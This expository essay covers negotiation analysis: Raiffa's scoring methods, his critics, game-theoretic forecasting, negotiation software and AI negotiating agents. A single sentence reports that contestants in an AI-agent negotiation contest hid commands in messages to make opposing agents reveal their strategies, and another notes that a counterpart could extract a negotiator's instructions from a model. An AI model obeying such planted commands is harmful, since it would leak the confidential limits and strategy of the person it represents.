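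In 2025, Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues, most of them at MIT, ran a much larger contest. People from around the world wrote instructions for AI agents, which negotiated with one another more than 180,000 times. Agents that behaved warmly, by asking questions and expressing thanks, reached more deals and did better on every main measure. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming value, but long, one-sided conversations tended to end in deadlock. The researchers did not assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better instructions in other ways. Some contestants used tricks that have no counterpart among people, such as hiding a command in a message to make the other agent reveal its strategy.

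Field results mostly concern one side's savings. Remko Van Hoek and colleagues, two of whom worked for Walmart, reported in *Harvard Business Review* in 2022 that Walmart had tried a chatbot from the company Pactum on Canadian suppliers whose contracts were too small for its buyers to negotiate individually. The chatbot reached deals with 64 percent of them, compared with the 20 percent Walmart had hoped for, and saved Walmart an average of 1.5 percent. Some suppliers received better payment or termination terms in return, but the figures do not include what these terms were worth to the suppliers.

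### Choosing a system

The choice of software depends heavily on who will see the preferences. A party that uses a spreadsheet can keep its preferences to itself. Inspire and Smartsettle need both sides' scores in one place, and Kersten and Noronha expected people in sensitive negotiations to use such features less if they doubted the operator. The parties can reduce the risk of disclosure by asking the operator to hold scores only for the issues they want to trade, and by leaving out their limits, as they could with a human analyst. A negotiator who gives instructions to a language model reveals them to the company that runs it, and possibly to a counterpart who knows how to extract them. She can withhold her real limit and have the model refer any final offer to her.

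The next choice is whether to share the software with the other side. A program that has both parties' scores can find trades that neither has noticed, but both have to accept the same system and report honestly, often when they trust each other least. A party that expects the other to exaggerate is better off using its own preparation tool. That party can still suggest a joint system after the agreement is signed, when a misleading report can do less harm.

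The number of issues matters too. The tenants in Parmar and Silpasuwanchai's study managed up to three issues without help and gained nothing from the display when there was only one. Their issues all counted equally, which made them easier to compare than those in most contracts, so the threshold may be lower in practice. A written list of priorities and a minimum is usually enough for three or fewer issues. With five or more, a scoring tool is worth using if the stakes justify the hours it takes. Ana and Ben stood to gain $5,000 each from the delay, which would not have paid for a facilitator and a week of preparation, but the paper mill's $90,000 would have.

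### Why adoption has been limited

Ordinary users have not found the software especially hard to use. Kersten and Noronha (1998) were surprised by how readily students and experienced negotiators accepted Inspire. But those users had signed up to learn and did not have to persuade an opponent or a superior to join them.

Spector wrote in 1993 that most diplomats and managers had no quantitative training and saw negotiation as an art, and that many delegations entered complicated talks having barely analyzed their own interests. He also blamed researchers for promoting their techniques before asking what negotiators needed to know. He expected staff to use the tools before negotiators did. Thiessen and McMahon cite Shell's finding that most negotiators who had finished a complex deal were tired and "wanted to stop", so right after a deal is a poor time for a program to propose another one.

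Vente and colleagues list three remaining obstacles for automated agents: getting people's preferences into a form the agent can use, coping with preferences that change over repeated dealings, and earning users' trust. Language models make the first much easier because users can describe what they want in plain words. But some models make arithmetic mistakes that a spreadsheet would not. In PieArena, GPT-4.1 calculated its payoffs correctly only about 5 percent of the time, while GPT-5.2 always did. The planning aid also made some weaker models less accurate, perhaps because it gave them more to keep track of. A user can avoid these errors by having the model write the messages and a scoring tool evaluate the offers.

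Walmart's chatbot avoided most of these obstacles. Unlike in bargaining over a police contract, one company decided to use the software, the preferences were its own, the contracts were small and similar, and the alternative was usually no negotiation.

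## Deciding how far to rely on formal analysis

Walmart could have a chatbot negotiate its small contracts because it was one company that knew what it wanted from them. A government preparing for a treaty conference has a harder task. Suppose six countries that share a river are about to meet for two weeks to agree on cleaning it up, and one of the smaller countries is sending two officials, who have a month to prepare. They could spend the month scoring possible treaties, as American teams did before the talks on the Panama Canal and the Philippine bases, or they could telephone the other delegations, read about water treatment and rehearse their arguments. Raiffa's critics disagree about how much of the month should go to scoring, and Raiffa had doubts too.

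### Art, science and the gap between them

Raiffa opens his 1982 book by loosely defining "science" as systematic analysis for solving problems and "art" as interpersonal skill, the ability to convince and be convinced, a stock of bargaining ploys, and the wisdom to know when and how to use them. He thought that writers had documented the art well over the centuries, while the science was undeveloped and hard for practitioners to use. Negotiators need the same wisdom about when and how to use analytical techniques, so deciding how much to calculate is partly a matter of art.

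In his chapter on systems analysis and diplomacy, Raiffa admits that a great deal of profound theorizing about negotiation had "little or no impact on practice". He mainly blames poor communication between theorists and negotiators. They needed go-betweens who were comfortable in both worlds and could carry ideas in both directions, since many practitioners had insights that theorists lacked. Between 1986 and 1990, he and Roger Fisher tried to train young diplomats in the theory at two-week workshops in Salzburg. Most of the exercises had nothing to do with international disputes, because people often learn a new way of thinking more easily away from their own problems. For example, a team of Israelis and Palestinians might negotiate with a team of Greek and Turkish Cypriots about a quarrel in a local community.

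Analysts also kept their distance from the people they might have helped. Hugh Miser, who edited a handbook of systems analysis, complained in 1988 that they now gave almost all their attention to modeling, little to advice and often none to persuading anyone, and that this imbalance had been a problem at IIASA from the start. Because the institute could not take sides, modeling a river was safer for it than advising one of the countries along the river.

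Diplomats have practical reasons for doing without analysis too. Spector mentions that, besides lacking quantitative training, they often find that the information they need is expensive or arrives too late, and that few countries can afford a detailed study of every proposal. Their instructions may not help either. Raiffa describes committees of officials who give their negotiator an extreme position on every issue, because only that position satisfies every faction. When the other side suggests a trade, the negotiator has to go home and ask the committee. Raiffa would prefer instructions that rank the possible outcomes on each issue and say roughly how much each issue matters.

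In Frederick Mayer's experiments in the 1980s, a negotiator represented two people, one responsible for money and the other for time, who told him to balance their interests. This kept him from making trades based on differences in priorities with the other side. In the river talks, the neighbors might offer to pay for all the new treatment plants if the cleanup can start two years later. The finance ministry would be delighted and the environment ministry slightly unhappy. An official who has to please both equally would refuse, even though the finance ministry could compensate the environment ministry by funding another project.

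Scoring the options beforehand would expose this trade. But Raiffa warns against insisting that a government settle all its internal differences first. If the factions are too divided, it may be better to accept a less efficient treaty to keep some harmony at home. If the ministries disagree only about how much each issue matters, the two officials should therefore ask them to score the options together. If the coalition government might collapse over the answer, the officials would do better to make their own rough estimates and keep them private.

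### Forecasting an opponent without an equilibrium

The officials will also want to forecast what the other five delegations would accept. Raiffa would have them base the forecast on evidence and judgment, but many game theorists object that it would lack a foundation because the other delegations are reasoning about the talks too.

Both sides of this dispute published in *Management Science* in 1982, the year Raiffa's book appeared. Kadane and Larkey's *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* defended a position close to Raiffa's. They held that a player should assign probabilities to the other players' moves and choose the action with the best expected result, and that no principle of rationality dictates what those probabilities should be. The philosopher Isaac Levi explains in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* that Kadane and Larkey treated the other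 players' rationality, like their goals, as a question of fact, which a player should answer from what she knows of their past behavior. On this view, it matters a great deal whether people will meet once or many times, because each meeting supplies evidence.

The game theorist John Harsanyi replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that Kadane and Larkey were discarding important information, that the players are rational and expect each other to be. He added that even when players fall short of this, a theory of rational play can help a person form reasonable expectations about them.

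The double auction shows what is at stake. The buyer who values the item at 0.9 should bid 0.60 against an honest seller and about 0.68 against one who exaggerates by Chatterjee and Samuelson's rule. Harsanyi would have the buyer expect exaggeration, because a seller who thinks carefully will exaggerate. Kadane and Larkey would have him find out what sellers do. If he thinks the two kinds of seller equally likely, his expected profit from a bid of b is

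½ × b(0.9 − 3b/4) + ½ × (3/2)(b − 1/4)(0.8375 − 3b/4),

which is highest when he bids 0.65. In this case the dispute costs little. If he bids 0.68 and the seller turns out to be honest, he earns 0.265 on average instead of 0.270. If he bids 0.60 and she exaggerates, he earns 0.203 instead of 0.211.

In many negotiations, however, assuming that people are rational is not enough to predict the outcome. Liu and Xiong (2017), in *On the Decision-Theoretic Account of Game Theory with Subjective Probabilities*, discuss a couple who have forgotten whether they agreed to meet at a concert or a sports event and cannot call each other. Both going to the concert is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the sports event. Neither can work out where to go just from knowing that the other is rational. Bargaining often has the same structure. If Ana and Ben each wrote down one final price for the workshop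 and traded only if the two figures matched, every price from $200,000 to $240,000 would be an equilibrium.

Liu and Xiong add that an equilibrium requires players not only to be rational but also to forecast each other's choices correctly, which nothing guarantees. Players can also see evidence during play that others don't reason as the solution assumes. In one well-known game, two players take turns to stop or continue for up to 100 rounds, and in the standard solution the first player stops immediately. A player choosing in round 66 has already watched the other continue 33 times, so she can hardly keep assuming that he reasons as the solution requires.

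Later work has brought the two sides closer together. One approach keeps Harsanyi's assumption that players are rational but doesn't require their forecasts to be correct. Another, in *Note—Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior*, models competitors who are only partly rational. Adversarial risk analysis is the closest to Raiffa's approach. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) describe how the analyst assigns probabilities to an opponent's aims, resources, beliefs and kind of strategic reasoning. The buyer who gave even odds to an honest and an exaggerating seller was doing this in a small way. According to *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2019), the analyst solves the problem for only one player, which is easier than finding an equilibrium when the problem is complicated.

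This answers the charge that the forecaster ignores the opponent's reasoning, but her probabilities are still only as good as her judgment. In the early 1960s, Raiffa, Schlaifer and their students asked engineers and marketing specialists at companies such as DuPont and Ford to estimate uncertain quantities. They asked for ranges that should have contained the true figure half the time, but the ranges did so only about a third of the time. Raiffa responded by warning the experts that their replies would be inconsistent, asking each question in more than one way and discussing the discrepancies. He liked the statistician Jimmy Savage's remark that it was better to build "on shifting sands than on a void", meaning that imperfect judgments were better than none.

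The two officials can score their own options under either side's approach, since a game theorist also has to know what each player wants before looking for an equilibrium. The two sides disagree about the next step. Based on the evidence above, the officials should forecast their neighbors' behavior from past negotiations and make their forecast ranges wider than feels natural. They can then use game theory as a check by asking what a neighbor who knew their plan would do.

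### Two officials at a crowded conference

In the 1993 volume that Spector edited, the Austrian international lawyer Gerhard Hafner reviewed analytical methods from a negotiator's point of view. He thought most of them were useful before the talks, when a government is working out its interests and guessing at other countries' reactions, but he expected them to be much less useful once the talks began. He put the average delegation at no more than two people. Several committees may meet at once, so a small delegation misses some of the decisions, often has to make the others in great haste, and has nobody to spare for a computer model.

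Hafner's example is the clause on reservations, declarations by which a country exempts itself from part of a treaty. Delegates usually reach this clause at the end, when they have no time to study it. They can omit the clause and rely on general international law, allow reservations to certain articles, or forbid them. He also doubted that a delegation could say exactly how much weight it gives each issue.

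The officials can prepare for this problem at home, and they do not need precise weights. Suppose they care about getting all six countries to join and about holding them all to the same obligations. They might rate the three clauses from 0 to 100 on each aim:

| Clause | Getting countries to join | Equal obligations |
|---|---|---|
| No clause | 100 | 0 |
| Reservations to certain articles only | 80 | 60 |
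| No reservations allowed | 0 | 100 |

If w is the share of the total weight given to getting countries to join, the clauses score 100w, 60 + 20w and 100 − 100w. The middle clause is best whenever w is between one-third and three-quarters. The officials can probably agree that w is in that range without settling on an exact number, and the result is short enough to write on an index card. If they later learn that a neighbor will not join without full freedom to make reservations, they can see which rating has to change.

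Luxembourg used a similar aid on a larger scale. Times Higher Education's *When several fingers are in the pie* (2004), the management scholar Douglas Hague's review of Raiffa's second book, describes its case study of the European Union's decision to open up energy markets. Ireland and the Netherlands had each failed to bring the member states close to agreement while they held the EU presidency. When Luxembourg took over, its energy minister, Robert Goebbels, had his team gather information intensively and build a quick-reference matrix. He could then relate each possible concession to the countries' priorities and voting weights, and he achieved near-unanimity. The case comes from a doctoral thesis by one of the book's contributing authors, and the two earlier presidencies may have contributed much to the result. But it shows that a small country can use an analytical aid during talks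 if its staff have made it simple enough.

It also partly answers Hafner's warning that formal methods would widen the gap between countries because few can spare the staff, money and time for them. The warning holds for a large model such as RAINS, but an index card or a spreadsheet needs little more than the officials' time.

But simple tools do not overcome distrust. At the Law of the Sea conference, an American representative presented evidence that undersea resources near the coasts were very unevenly distributed, and argued that most developing countries would therefore gain from narrow national zones and a large area open to everyone. The developing countries successfully defended wide zones, which under the treaty can extend up to 350 nautical miles. Hafner reports that only a few countries benefited, most of them industrialized. At the same conference, delegates accepted the MIT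 calculations about mining only after a long effort to win their trust. The officials from the small country should therefore score the options for their own use and not expect the results to change a neighbor's mind.

Hafner also notes that countries sometimes value solidarity with their group above more concrete interests, and that opening speeches often disguise what a country wants. Calling the neighbors is therefore a better use of the first week than scoring their speeches.

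### Goals that change during the talks

Michael Wheeler, who taught negotiation at Harvard Business School, argued in *The Art of Negotiation* (2013) that negotiators cannot script the process. They learn what is possible, and sometimes what they want, by talking to the other side, so they have to improvise. If he is right, the officials could spend a month scoring possible treaties and then be offered a very different one.

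In Spector's volume, I. William Zartman, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, had applied a similar argument to scoring models. He wrote that their fixed options stifle the creativity that negotiators need. The most valuable step is often to redefine the problem, which gives the parties new options and new preferences. Nobody can score these options or check whether they are efficient until somebody has thought of them.

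Before the Camp David summit, for example, an Israeli official scoring the future of the Sinai airfields would naturally have listed two outcomes, keeping them and giving them up. That score sheet would not have helped him think of a third, American money for replacements inside Israel. But if he had also written down why the airfields mattered, such as the protection they gave and the cost of replacing them, he could have judged the new proposal quickly.

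Raiffa's advice that countries relate their trade-offs on issues to their underlying interests is the best reply to Wheeler and Zartman, because interests usually change less during the talks than options do. Zartman also thought scoring could indirectly help creativity. Negotiators often leave out issues that would make the agreement more valuable for everyone, and calculating the best available treaty can draw attention to what they are missing.

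He also objected that scores leave out how the parties feel about the process. He described negotiation as a substitute for combat, in which people's satisfaction depends on the process as well as the result. The public at home has to see that its negotiators fought for what they got. Suppose the neighbors' opening offer on the first morning scores 80 and the officials' minimum is 50. If the officials accept at once, their parliament may suspect that they could have got more, and the neighbors may wonder whether they offered too much. The officials can use the score to decide how much they would risk by arguing for another week, but they have to judge for themselves how much of a fight the public expects.

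The argument about improvisation is a reason for the officials to score their interests and a few sample packages in a form they can revise overnight, rather than spend the whole month on a complete list of options.

### Justice, rights and people outside the room

In *Bargaining and Compromise*, Luban (1985) questions the aim everyone so far has agreed on, a treaty that serves the parties well. Luban, a philosopher, was reviewing Raiffa's 1982 book together with *Getting to Yes* and other work on settling disputes. In his version of the rich man/poor man dilemma, Rich offers Poor $100 of the $1,000 and threatens to walk away, and Poor, who needs the money, accepts. They may be equally satisfied if $100 means as much to Poor as $900 does to Rich. The deal is also efficient, since any division of the full $1,000 is. Luban still expects most people to find it outrageous, partly because Rich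 obtained it by economic bullying.

Luban also doubts that a selfish negotiator has any reason to look for joint gains. In his example, A can choose an approach in which A gains 2 and B loses 2, or one in which each gains 1. He thinks A would have to choose the second to follow Raiffa, which would require some fellow feeling for B. But A would be worse off under the second approach, so switching to it is not a joint gain in Raiffa's sense. If the numbers are sums of money, B gains 3 from the switch and can pay A 2 to accept it. A then has 3 and B has lost only 1, so both are better off than under the first approach. A needs no fellow feeling for this, though B still ends up with a loss and may reasonably call the result unfair.

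Luban's concern about rights and outsiders is harder to answer. He describes a lawyer who sued her firm for sex discrimination after it refused to make her a partner. The Supreme Court ruled that the law against discrimination applied to such decisions. She then settled with the firm for an undisclosed sum, so no court examined how it promoted people. The settlement presumably suited both parties, but other women at the firm lost a public judgment that might have helped them. By settling, a person also gives up what Luban calls "voice", the chance to have their arguments about facts and principles heard in public.

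In the river talks, the outsiders might be the people of a village that has no delegation. Suppose the six governments would all save money by moving a factory's outflow to a point just above the village. Each government's score rises by 5 points, so by Raiffa's definition this is a joint gain, although the village can no longer drink its water. Adding the village's water to the template as another issue only partly solves the problem, because additive scoring allows enough of one thing to make up for the loss of another. If clean water is worth 15 points, any savings worth more than 15 will outweigh it.

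An analyst can handle this by scoring only the treaties that respect the village's right to clean water. This works mathematically, but someone has to decide which rights to protect in this way, and the scores cannot be used to make that decision. The officials should therefore consult people who will not take part in the negotiation before they draw up the template. Afterward, a public debate in parliament on ratifying the treaty can give the village some of the voice that Luban wants, if the officials explain what they traded.

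Luban also recognizes the case for trading. An environmental group that goes to court to save a wilderness may win everything or lose everything. Suppose the group has a 30 percent chance of saving all 1,000 acres, and the developer offers to spare 600. If the group cares only about acres, it should settle, because a trial would save 300 on average. Luban calls this the paradox of compromise. People committed to a principle want to see it put into practice, which usually means giving up part of it, and if they refuse to compromise they may achieve none of it.

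The method of finding joint gains makes the paradox worse in one respect. Negotiators often reach agreement by splitting an issue into parts and trading one for another. Luban imagines a country in which half the people think income should depend on need and the other half think it should depend on work. They compromise by paying people according to their work and supporting those who cannot meet their basic needs. Everyone accepts the package even though nobody believes in the principle it expresses. The river officials face this problem less often than legislators do, because most of their issues concern money, dates and quantities. If a neighbor treats something as a matter of principle, such as sovereignty over its own stretch of the river, the officials should be slow to assume that the neighbor would trade it.

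### How the measurable drives out the rest

Long before his critics wrote, Raiffa had seen analysts leave out what was hard to measure. In the summer of 1964 he reviewed the methods in reports by RAND, a research organization that advised the American government. He recalls in his memoir that "all too often, the hard drove out the soft", and that the reports often neglected competing objectives, so the analysts were looking for the best way to achieve the wrong goal.

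Raiffa's first remedy was more theory. He wrote a RAND report on decisions with several objectives, which he and Keeney later developed into the scoring methods that negotiators use. These methods let an analyst score clean water or national pride alongside money. This makes soft considerations harder to forget, but it can also lead the analyst to leave out any that nobody is willing to put a number on.

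Late in life, Raiffa wrote that he had "completely missed the boat" in his 1968 textbook because the elegance of the mathematics had led him to neglect the beginning of an analysis. He had said little about how to recognize a problem, work out one's objectives and think of alternatives. *Smart Choices* was partly an attempt to correct this. He saw the same drift in operations research, the field in which he had started, as practitioners moved from using simple mathematics on messy military problems to using advanced mathematics on tidy ones.

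In Indisputably's *Symposium Book Club*, Sanda Kaufman, who learned negotiation from Raiffa, says that he took negotiators' skill for granted and neglected the design of the process. But she defends his priorities, arguing that people who negotiate for large groups should care more about what is at stake for those groups than about emotions or style, though this may not hold for a quarrel between friends.

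When Raiffa had to choose between Columbia and Harvard in 1957, he and his wife made what he calls a "primitive" analysis with ten objectives. Harvard won so easily that they did not need a refined model. The two officials can approach the river treaty in the same way. They can start by listing everything their country cares about, including what they cannot measure, and use numbers only where doing so would help them choose between real alternatives.

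### Signs of too much analysis or too little

A delegation is probably relying too heavily on formal analysis if:

- its members argue over weights when every plausible weight leads to the same choice;
- they can defend a proposal only by quoting its total score;
- the score sheet has the same options after a week of talks as it had on the first day;
- everything on the sheet is a sum of money or a physical quantity;
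- they have filled in the other side's preferences without talking to anyone from the other side.

Officials may have done too little analysis if they cannot say what their country will do if the talks fail, or if they have to telephone home whenever someone proposes a trade. They may also accept a treaty that is worse than no treaty. Kaufman reports that students and real negotiators do this because they have come to value cooperation for its own sake. She has also seen groups choose a bland option that nobody objects to instead of working hard to reach a better one.

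Another sign is that the negotiators settle each subject separately, near the middle. Suppose the river conference has one committee on pollution limits and another on costs. The small country gives 80 of its 100 points to the limits and 20 to the costs, and an upstream neighbor does the reverse. If each committee splits its subject evenly, both countries score 50. If the small country gets its way on the limits and the neighbor on the costs, both score 80. Raiffa thinks real negotiators often miss such trades because each committee tries to finish its own work. He would have each committee bring back a range of efficient agreements, so that the heads of delegation can trade between subjects.

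The officials can stop refining the scores when no plausible change would alter what they do next. They reached that point on the reservations clause as soon as they agreed that the weight on getting countries to join was between one-third and three-quarters. The division of costs may be worth several days' work, because a small change in the weights could decide which of two offers they accept. They should spend any remaining time telephoning the other five delegations.
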